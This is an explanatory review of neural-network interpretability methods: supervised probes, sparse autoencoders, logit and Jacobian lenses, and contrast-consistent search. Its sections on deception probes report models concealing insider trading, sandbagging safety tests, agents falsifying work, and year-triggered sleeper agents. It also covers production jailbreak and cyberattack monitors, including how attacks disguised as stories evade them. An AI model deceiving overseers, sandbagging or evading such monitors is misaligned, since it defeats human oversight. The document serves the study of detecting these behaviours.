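# Supervised classification, unsupervised discovery and direct decoding as routes to interpreting neural networks

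## Three ways to read a neural network

Interpretability research studies what trained neural networks represent internally and how they compute their outputs. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure, but training sets the constants in those operations, called weights. The network's learned knowledge is stored in these millions or billions of unlabelled numbers. Interest in interpretability is partly practical. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, and that a model's intentions may not appear in its outputs.

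Researchers have three broad ways to interpret the numbers inside a neural network. They can train a classifier on labelled examples of a chosen concept, run an algorithm that searches for recurring structure without labels, or decode the numbers using the network's own output layer and other weights.

### One prompt through a transformer

Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. GPT-2, a transformer language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is convenient to study because it is tiny by present standards, with about 1.56 billion weights in its largest version. In *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) gave it a two-sentence prompt. The first sentence is about how people sometimes use the word "plasma" for a state of matter. The second breaks off at "Other times, when people say", and GPT-2 has to predict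 what comes next.

A preprocessing step first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. For each position in the prompt, the network then looks up the token's vector of 1,600 numbers in a table called the embedding matrix.

Then come 48 layers. A layer is one round of processing: it takes in the vectors, computes an update for each and adds the update on. Attention, the first half of a layer, moves information between positions, so the vector at the final "say" can pick up something about the earlier "plasma". The other half, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number that results, and multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out a rescaling step, each layer does this:

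new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update

Because every layer only adds, the vector at any depth equals the original embedding plus all the updates so far. This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, and what one layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it.

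After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which turns its 1,600 numbers into 50,257 scores, one per vocabulary token. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. For this prompt, the most probable token is "plasma", which is correct.

An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one position. It is usually written h, and m is its number of entries, here 1,600. Elhage and colleagues report that m ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Activations change with every prompt, while weights stay fixed after training. Even for a ten-token prompt, GPT-2 computes 480 residual-stream activations, counting one per layer and position. They contain 768,000 numbers in total, too many for anyone to read by eye.

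### Concepts as directions

Asking what each of the 1,600 entries in the residual stream stands for mostly fails. Elhage and colleagues explain that if you rotate the whole stream and adjust all the matrices that read from or write to it to match, the network behaves exactly as before. So nothing singles out any individual entry as a unit of meaning.

Inside an MLP, the individual entries, or neurons, have a special status because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. But neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars.

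Researchers therefore look at directions, meaning particular combinations of all the entries. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks store concepts as directions. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats the classic example from work on word vectors, in which subtracting the vector for "women" from the vector for "men" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". The common difference looks like a direction for gender.

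Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state the hypothesis as a sum:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Each w is a fixed direction, and each f measures how strongly the input has some property. If one property is "written in French" and another is "mentions a dog", a French sentence about a dog should produce an activation close to the sum of the French direction, the dog direction and the directions for the sentence's other properties. A feature is a property that the network itself represents, whether or not any method has found it.

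The direction that writes a feature into the activation is generally not the direction that reads it out. Suppose a layer has only two dimensions, with French written along (1, 0) and dog along (1, 1). With amounts f and d, the activation is (f + d, d). Measuring French along its own direction gives f + d, which includes the amount of dog. The correct readout is (1, −1), which gives exactly f. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) builds a general argument on this distinction and treats the hypothesis as a family of claims: that a concept is a displacement between activations, that a linear formula can read it, that activations are sums of feature directions, or that a concept occupies a flat subspace of one or more dimensions. Evidence for one claim doesn't automatically support the others, even when a computer stores all the relevant objects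 as lists of m numbers.

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) analysed a simplified mathematical model of next-token prediction. They showed that the training objective and the bias of gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, together favour linear representations of concepts, and they confirmed some of the theory's predictions in LLaMA-2. We should therefore expect linear representations, though not everywhere. Barez and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that linear features best represent all concepts, from a weak version that covers only some. The weak version has decent support, but the strong one faces counterexamples. For instance, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture.

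In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. Reading one feature therefore picks up some of the others, but this causes little error as long as few features are active at once.

### Where the meaning comes from, and what has to be fitted

Earlier surveys sorted interpretability methods differently. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) grouped them by whether they explain a network's weights, neurons, subnetworks or representations. Bereska and Gavves contrasted top-down work, which starts from a human concept, with bottom-up work, which starts from the network's components. Neither scheme quite captures the present disagreement, because a classifier and an unlabelled search can study the same activations and still give results that deserve different kinds of trust.

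The three methods differ in where the meaning of the result comes from and in how much the researcher has to fit. Supervised classification takes the meaning from human labels, unsupervised discovery from statistical regularity, and direct decoding from the network's own later processing. The amount of fitting matters because anything fitted can bring in structure of its own.

In supervised classification, labels determine in advance what the classifier's output means. To look for French, a researcher collects passages, labels each as French or not, runs them through the network and records the activation vector h at one layer. The researcher then fits a probe, a small classifier that compares a weighted sum of the entries of h with a threshold. For GPT-2, this means fitting 1,601 numbers. The probe covers only the property that was labeled.

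Unsupervised discovery draws meaning from statistical regularity. Its best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, which learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary:

z = σ(Uh + b), and then ĥ = Dz + c

Here U and b turn the activation h into a long list z, σ is a nonlinear function that leaves most of that list at zero, and D and c rebuild an approximation ĥ of h. Training penalises the squared difference between h and ĥ and, in the basic design, the total activity in z. Each entry of the dictionary is called a latent. Somebody has to look at the passages that activate a latent and propose a name for it. A latent may not match a feature of the network, so the two words are not interchangeable.

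Fitting an SAE is a much larger job than fitting a probe. An SAE for GPT-2 with sixteen latents per dimension would have 25,600 latents and about 82 million fitted parameters. Shi and colleagues cite SAEs with 16 million latents for GPT-4, and note that one open collection of SAEs for the layers of Google's Gemma 2 models took more than a fifth as much computing power as training GPT-3.

Direct decoding interprets an activation using the network's own later processing. The simplest tool is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in the same post as the plasma prompt. It takes an activation from the middle of the network and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers. The output is a ranked list of vocabulary tokens, and nothing has to be fitted. On a passage from the middle of the GPT-3 paper's abstract, where the text was about to complete the word "autoregressive",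 the lens's output tended towards "autoreceptor" in GPT-2's intermediate layers and changed to the right ending in later ones. On the plasma prompt, the right answer appeared only in the very last layers. According to the post, the lens shows some of what an activation holds, and there is probably more that never looks like a prediction about tokens.

Newer lenses rely on slightly more than the network's own weights. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activation shifts the final-layer vectors at the same position and later ones, then average over 1,000 prompts to get one m-by-m matrix. This matrix stands in for all the layers that the logit lens skips, and the network's own unembedding then converts the result into token scores. The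 method still needs no labels. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

Many methods combine these routes. A verbalizer is a language model trained to take an activation as input and describe it or answer questions about it. Its training usually needs target answers, much as a probe needs labels, but Barez and colleagues report that developers typically start from a copy of the network under study, so the verbalizer relies partly on the network's own mechanisms to interpret the activation. Shi and colleagues describe another combination, in which Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary from labelled properties on one narrow grammatical task and then used it as a benchmark for SAEs trained without labels.

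Neuroscientists met a similar choice when studying the brain. They can train a linear classifier to tell from a recorded pattern of activity whether a person saw a cat or a dog. They have also searched for sparse structure without labels, though less directly. In the 1990s researchers broke natural images, rather than brain recordings, into sparse components and found that these closely matched the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex, which was a surprise. Barez and colleagues count this work among the direct ancestors of SAEs. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, defend the classifier as a test of whether a brain region holds some information in a format that downstream neurons could use. But they write that it reveals "the products, not the process" of the brain's computation. They also use the cat-and-dog example to show how easily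 a classifier's success can be over-read. A classifier trained and tested on the same few pictures would work even on signals from the retina, which doesn't represent categories. It has to succeed on new cats and new dogs before its success is much evidence about categories. They add that a decoder meant as a model of the brain should run forward, towards action, rather than back to the stimulus. A lens on a language model does run forward, and it can use the model's real output layer, which has no counterpart in a brain recording.

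### How strong a claim is

"The network represents French" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement between supporters of the different routes comes from interpreting it differently. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. The table restates them in plainer terms, with invented examples.

| Claim about the property | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
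| Present | Some reader of the activation beats a guess made without it | A classifier that sees activations picks out French passages more often than one that always answers "English" |
| Accessible to a given reader | A named type of reader recovers the property to a stated accuracy | A linear probe separates French from English with almost no errors |
| Identified as the network's own unit | The method finds the actual direction, not just something that correlates with it | In a toy network where a researcher set the French direction by hand, the method returns that direction, not a blend of "French" and "formal letter" |
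| Replaceable by a substitute | The network behaves the same when a reconstruction takes the activation's place | With an SAE's output swapped in, the network still predicts the same French words |
| Used in behaviour | Changing the feature changes behaviour in the expected way | Removing the French direction damages predictions on French text and leaves English alone |
| Explained as part of a mechanism | The account predicts results that played no part in building it | An account of how accents and word endings add up to "French" correctly predicts the response to a made-up word |

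The levels run roughly from weak to strong, but Shi and colleagues state explicitly that a higher level doesn't always imply the lower ones. A probe can read a property perfectly without finding the direction the network uses for it, and a substitute can preserve the network's behaviour while computing it differently. A negative result should also be reported with the method used to read the network. A nonlinear probe may succeed where a linear one fails, so the linear probe's failure doesn't show that the property is absent.

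A network may rely very little on a feature that researchers find in it. Shi and colleagues recount a study of the Pythia language models in which single neurons detected French text, both in a model with 70 million weights and in one with 6.9 billion. Ablating one such neuron, that is, removing its contribution, raised the prediction error by 8% in the smaller model but by only 0.2% in the larger one.

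Their survey sorts methods into four families, which correspond fairly well to the three routes. Probes and other supervised directions belong to supervised classification and can normally support claims of accessibility. Sparse dictionaries, including SAEs, belong to unsupervised discovery and are meant to support claims of identification. A third family, functional replacement, trains a sparse substitute for part of the network's computation. A transcoder, for instance, learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. Functional replacement uses no labels, so it also belongs to unsupervised discovery, but it is meant to support the claim that the substitute can perform the original's function.

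Parameter decomposition, the remaining family, splits the trained weights into simple components, few of which matter on any one input. It goes with direct decoding here because it takes apart the network itself to explain its mechanism. The fit is loose because an algorithm still has to learn the components without labels, much as an SAE learns its dictionary.

Lenses are not among the four families. On the six-level scale, a lens readout is evidence of accessibility to one particular decoder, the network's own output layer. This decoder is more interesting than an arbitrary classifier because it is part of the network. But the network applies it only at the end of its computation, so if a word appears in a lens at layer 20, a separate intervention is needed to show that the network used it.

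## The case for supervised classification

People who run a language model usually know what they are worried about, such as users asking for help with a cyberattack or the model lying about its own work. Supporters of supervised classification say these operators should name that property, label examples of it and fit the simplest classifier that works. Anyone can then measure the classifier's error rate on new examples. Monitoring with a linear probe also takes little extra compute, because the network already computes the activations and the probe adds only one weighted sum per token.

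The method dates from about 2016, when Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio fitted linear classifiers to the successive layers of image-recognition networks and found that deeper layers made the classes easier to separate. Language researchers took it up, and Barez and colleagues describe studies between 2016 and 2019 that tested whether activations contained information such as sentence length or syntactic category. Those studies used probes to learn about networks, whereas in much of the recent work researchers just want a good detector.

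### Fitting a probe, step by step

The researcher first chooses a layer. Early layers mostly process individual tokens, so researchers usually choose a middle layer for abstract concepts. The choice matters more in some cases than in others. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes with different settings and scored them by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). The choice among three layers explained only 2.7% of the variation in scores. But when Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, moved their probe from a fifth of the way through a network to two-thirds, its AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.84 on one kind of lie and fell from 0.64 to 0.31 on another. It is safer to try several layers and pick one using data that isn't in the final test.

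The next choice is which token positions to use. In a GPT-style model, attention only moves information forward, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. The common alternative to using that activation alone is to score every token and average the scores.

Next, the researcher collects labelled activations. Ideally, the positive and negative examples differ only in the property of interest. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research came close to this in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), whose method Natarajan and colleagues describe. Each pair contains two copies of the same factual statement, one after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and the other after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers discard the statement's last five tokens, so the probe gets only activations from before the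 statement turns out to be true or false. The label is which instruction preceded the statement, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.

Logistic regression then fits a weight for every entry of the activation h, plus a constant b:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here p is the estimated probability that the property is present. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −log p over the positive examples and −log(1 − p) over the negative ones, so confident mistakes raise the average the most. It usually also penalises large weights. In GPT-2's 1,600 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any 1,601 points, however they are labelled. A perfect score on the training examples therefore means very little, and a probe fitted to random labels is a useful baseline.

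The researcher needs a threshold to turn p into a decision. A common method is to run the probe on ordinary, harmless text and set the threshold so that the probe flags only 1% of it. Even this threshold may produce too many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. A monitor that catches 95% of attacks with a 1% false-positive rate raises 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

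Finally, the researcher tests the probe on held-out examples, and then on examples that differ from the training data in the ways real inputs will. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) were unusually thorough about this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They chose thresholds on one set of distributions and tested on others, including traffic from a different Google product, conversations with several turns and prompts close to a million tokens long.

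### Logistic regression and the mean difference

Another way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples. This takes less compute because it needs no optimisation. The score of a new activation is its dot product with this mean-difference direction, and the natural threshold is halfway between the scores of the two averages.

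The two-dimensional toy layer, where the network represents French along (1, 0) and dog along (1, 1), shows how the two methods can give different results. In this example, there are 40 passages, ten at each of four activations, and one label in ten is wrong.

| Amount of French | Amount of dog | Activation | Labelled French | Labelled not French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | (2, 0) | 9 | 1 |
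| 2 | 3 | (5, 3) | 9 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 9 |
| 0 | 3 | (3, 3) | 1 | 9 |

The passages labelled French average (3.3, 1.5) and the others average (1.7, 1.5), so the mean difference is (1.6, 0). The classifier therefore uses only the first entry, with its threshold at the halfway point, 2.5. It misses the French passages without dogs, whose first entry is 2, and flags the dog passages that aren't French, whose first entry is 3. It agrees with 20 of the 40 labels, no better than chance. Its AUC is 0.70, so the ranking holds some information that the threshold discards.

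Logistic regression gives w ≈ (2.2, −2.2) and b ≈ −2.2. At (5, 3) the sum is 2.2 × 2 − 2.2 = 2.2, and sigmoid(2.2) gives a predicted probability of 0.9. At (3, 3) the sum is −2.2, so the predicted probability is 0.1. These probabilities match the proportions in the table. The classifier's predictions match 36 of the 40 labels, and the other four labels are wrong.

The mean difference fails here because it ignores how activations vary within each class. If both classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear direction is Σ⁻¹ times the mean difference. In this example, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns (1.6, 0) into a multiple of (1, −1), the right readout for French.

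The mean difference, however, points along (1, 0), the direction in which the network writes French, so it is the better vector to add for steering the network towards French. It often works well for detection too. Shi and colleagues recount a test on 500 concepts in which mean-difference directions and linear probes were about equally good. They also point out that the mean difference misses a property that changes the spread of the activations but not their average.

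### From a classifier to the network's sensitivity

A probe shows that a property is readable from a network's activations, but researchers often want to know whether the network's output responds to that property. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Been Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to use a probe to answer that question. To test whether an image classifier's "zebra" score responds to stripes, they would first collect pictures of stripes and random pictures and fit a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer. They would then take the vector v perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary and pointing towards the stripes, which they called a concept activation vector.

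Let g be the rest of the network, from that layer to the zebra score. The sensitivity for one picture is the directional derivative

S = ∇g(h)·v

which is the rate at which the score changes as you push the activation a tiny distance towards stripes. Kim and colleagues summarised a concept by the share of zebra pictures with a positive S. They repeated the whole procedure with fresh sets of random pictures, to rule out concepts whose result was an accident of the sample.

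In the toy layer, the logistic classifier gives v = (1, −1), if we ignore the vector's length. If the later layers compute the score of a French word as 3h₁ − 3h₂, the gradient is (3, −3) and S is 6, so the score is sensitive to French, as expected.

The choice of classifier can change the answer, though. Suppose the later layers compute h₁ + h₂ instead, which equals the amount of French plus twice the amount of dog. French affects this score, but the dot product of the gradient, (1, 1), with the classifier's vector, (1, −1), is zero. This is because moving one step along that vector adds two units of French and removes one unit of dog, and the effects cancel. The direction (1, 0), which the mean difference recovers, gives the correct sensitivity of 1. A derivative only describes tiny changes around one input, so larger interventions are needed to confirm the result.

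### Probes for deceptive statements

Recent work has focused most on deception, which is hard to judge from outputs alone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on those simple honest and deceptive pairs, then tested it in much richer situations, in which Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety test. The probe's AUC was above 0.96, a strong result for a linear classifier trained only on sentence fragments.

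The team's reported detection rate, at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false-positive rate, needs correcting. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the released code set its threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the method called for averages over whole responses. With the right threshold, the rate on one of the datasets fell from 96% to 73.2%. The probe still picks up a real signal, but it would miss about a quarter of the deceptive responses in that dataset.

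Cooney and colleagues then tried this type of probe on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, using prompts that told or pushed the models to lie. The median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, was 0.84, and the probes were generally more accurate on more capable models. That trend is encouraging for supporters of this approach, who need it to keep working as models improve, but the study only covers lies that a prompt induced.

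A probe with a high AUC can also miss many cases when few false positives are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes for falsification by AI agents that use tools. It replayed transcripts of Google's Gemini through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed the smaller model's activations. The AUC was 0.979, but the probe caught 56.8% of the falsified runs when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% at 1%. Replaying transcripts makes it possible to monitor a model whose activations are private, but the probe has access only to how GLM represents the transcript, not to what Gemini represented when it acted.

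### Monitors that run in production

The best evidence for supervised classification comes from companies that use it. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed probes now used in public versions of Gemini. Having another language model read every prompt is the obvious alternative, and it works well, but it can double the cost of the service if the second model is as capable as the first.

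The researchers started with a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens. It missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts because averaging dilutes the attack's score. Suppose an attack takes up 500 tokens that score +6 each, in a prompt of 900,000 tokens where everything else scores −1. The average is −0.996, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt. Their chosen probe instead averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window, so the same attack would score about +6. This probe is also nonlinear and somewhat more complicated than the first, because it passes each activation through a small neural network and learns how much weight to give each token.

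| Monitor | Ordinary requests flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Attacks disguised by an AI missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Chosen probe | 0.7% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reading the prompt | 0.7% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 41.76% | 3.71% |
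| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.3% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

The last column combines nine kinds of error, including some not shown in the table. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms annoy ordinary users. On this measure, the chosen probe comes close to Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It was trained only on short prompts. Training a similar probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

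The probe and the language model work better together in a cascade, where the probe decides the clear cases and passes only prompts with middling scores to the language model. A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, and some cascades beat Flash at around a fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the ranking of the best systems by error is tentative, but the difference in cost is clear. None of these systems is close to secure against a determined attacker. The chosen probe missed 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories, and Flash missed 21%.

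Anthropic has taken the same approach. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes on a model's activations performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, while adding almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the company's newer system, which combines such probes with external classifiers to defend against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the previous system added 23.7% to computation and the new one adds about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the new system refused 0.05% of production traffic. Over more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, no single attack got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an undefended model would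 give. These figures show that activation probes are useful in a real defence, but they don't measure how well a probe would do alone, because the probes are only one part of the system.

### What goes wrong, and what supporters reply

Supervised classification needs labelled examples. Experts can provide these for cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind had security experts write and label some. Lies are much harder to label, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. Researchers often test lie detectors on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known property, such as secretly knowing the user's gender and denying it. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of these and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Some may just have learned to give the false answer automatically. Cooney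 and colleagues also had a model check the answers in one widely used set of lies about hazardous knowledge, and it disagreed with 34% of the lie labels. A probe that scores badly on such data may therefore detect lies better than its score suggests.

Supporters answer that better labels are possible, and Cooney and colleagues made some. They trained 13 models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and then deny it in their answer. They also checked whether the belief showed up when nobody had asked about it. One model trained to believe that the user was a woman translated "I went" into French with the feminine "allée". The researchers acknowledge that this approach is somewhat circular. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a kind of lie detection, so the labelled set can include only lies that someone could already detect another way.

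Even with good labels, a probe may learn something that only correlates with the property. Natarajan and colleagues observed that the standard deception probe often flags harmless fiction. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answers a question about the 737 MAX's software, and the probe marks the answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may respond to a mismatch between the answer and what the role called for.

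The usual remedy is to add the confusing cases to the training set as negatives. Google DeepMind's set includes legitimate questions that resemble attacks, such as how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach, but the chosen probe still flagged 6.7% of new questions of that type. Supporters can also argue that a detector doesn't have to isolate the exact property to be useful. Barez and colleagues accept this for a safety filter, but say that a probe's success is no evidence that the network uses what the probe reads. The argument is reasonable for a filter whose alarms lead to a more careful check, but weak for treating the absence of an alarm as proof that a model is honest.

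Distribution shift is the biggest problem for supervised probes. Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard deception probe on ten datasets with Google's Gemma 2 9B model, and its AUC ranged from 0.984 down to 0.374, with a mean of 0.689. Moustafa and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.47 for logistic probes across four kinds of lie and two layers. On one kind, where a model denies having hazardous knowledge, the AUC was about 0.14, so the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its scores would give a good detector, but you would need labels from the new setting to know to do that. In tests by Cooney and colleagues, the balanced accuracy of the Apollo-style probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on 13 models trained to lie. Its AUC on those models was still 0.75, which suggests that part of the problem was a threshold set on ordinary text. A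 probe that reads the activation when the model answers "did you lie?" did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65.

Defenders of supervised probes reply that the information is still there and that the probes were trained on the wrong examples. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same dataset, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. *Beyond Liars' Bench* reports an average of 0.93 for the same kind of test, compared with the 0.47 above. More flexible classifiers didn't close the gap, and a quadratic probe averaged only 0.42. Natarajan and colleagues therefore recommend giving up on a universal lie detector and training a separate probe for each type of deception that matters, such as concealment or lying under pressure. Picking the best of these probes for each dataset raised the mean AUC to 0.797, but that choice used the dataset's labels. The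 best single probe chosen in advance reached only 0.721. In artificial tests where the type of deception was known, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

This reply is convincing for misuse, because a company can collect examples of each new kind of attack and retrain. It is less convincing for a model that strategically deceives its developers. Nobody has natural examples of such deception to fit a probe to, and model organisms are built on a guess about what it would look like.

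The last objection is that the list of concepts is fixed in advance. A probe for French can't identify a passage as German. This hardly matters when the aim is to watch for a known danger, and supervised directions have generally outperformed sparse autoencoders on concepts already named. A probe can also generalise beyond its training examples. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gives 2024. The researchers computed a mean-difference direction from generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" or "no". None of the examples contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour, but the direction still identified the triggered cases with an AUC above 99%.

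MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the two groups were easy to separate because the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would have worked. A subtler change might have been harder to find. Someone also still had to think of asking about danger.

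## The case for unsupervised discovery

Supporters of unsupervised discovery argue that with labels, researchers can only test for concepts they already thought to look for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that researchers must also define each concept precisely enough to build a dataset for it. In unsupervised discovery, an algorithm finds recurring structure in the activations, and people then interpret it.

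### Component analysis and why it runs out of directions

The oldest such algorithm is principal component analysis, or PCA. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. An m-dimensional space has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, so PCA returns at most m.

PCA also tends to return directions that blend concepts. On the 40 toy passages used earlier to compare classifiers, French lies along (1, 0) and dog along (1, 1), but PCA's directions are about (0.78, 0.63) and (0.63, −0.78), neither of which is the direction for French or dog.

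Independent component analysis (ICA) drops the right-angle requirement and looks for directions whose amounts are statistically independent. In this example, it would recover both French and dog. But conventional ICA treats each activation as a mixture of m independent amounts, produced by an m-by-m matrix, and recovers them by inverting that matrix. If the layer also stores a third feature, ICA has no component left for it. Shi and colleagues explain that this is why researchers who study superposition turned to dictionaries with more than m entries.

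### Training networks to have meaningful coordinates

Disentangled representation learning was an earlier attempt to get around the problem, by training networks whose individual coordinates have meaning from the start. Its best-known method is the β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017. An autoencoder squeezes an input, such as a picture, into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. The β-VAE's encoder outputs a mean and a spread for every coordinate of the code, and training minimises

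reconstruction error + β × (divergence of the code from independent standard bell curves)

A coordinate must depart from the standard bell curve to carry information about the picture, and training penalises that departure. Setting β above 1 increases the penalty and pushes the network towards a compact code with independent coordinates. On simple images of shapes, some coordinates each came to control a single property, such as position or size.

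In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone can't guarantee this result. Points drawn from independent standard bell curves form a round cloud that looks the same however you rotate it. A code with one coordinate for size and another for position therefore fits the data no better than a rotated code in which each coordinate mixes the two. Choosing between them requires a further assumption.

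The approach also has a practical drawback. It produces a new network with readable coordinates rather than explaining an existing one such as GPT-4. Most later work therefore searches the activations of an existing network without changing it. To choose among the possible sets of features, this work assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active on any one input.

### Searching for truth without labels

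Human labels are least useful where humans don't know the answer, and a language model may hold information that its output contradicts. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore tried to find a direction for truth in the model's activations using logic instead of labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation must have opposite truth values. They expected few other features of a language model to behave this way.

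CCS states each yes-or-no question with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the two activations. The most obvious difference between them is the final word. To remove it, the researchers subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". They then fit a linear probe that gives a probability of being true to each version, p⁺ and p⁻, by minimising the average of

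[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A useless probe that always outputs 0.5 would make this term zero, but the confidence term adds 0.25 to its loss on each question. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of only 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues measured each probe's accuracy with each end treated as "true" and kept the higher result.

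Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Another test put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the information was still recoverable from the model's activations.

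However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions instead of truth. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions that mention an animal, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for the rest. Both terms of the loss would then be zero on every question, whatever the right answers are.

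The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that training would find it. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. On Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and a clustering algorithm separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and so did CCS from many of its random starting points. Similarly, when the prompt included a more natural distraction, the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these methods find whatever is most prominent in the activations.

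Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found a reason for this in the loss. The confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 or 1, and the easiest way to get them is to choose a direction along which the activations vary a lot. On five datasets where CCS works well, a probe trained with the confidence term alone averaged between 81% and 100% accuracy, compared with 60% to 70% for the consistency term alone. The consistency term, which expresses the logical requirement that motivated the method, therefore contributed less to accuracy than the method's name suggests.

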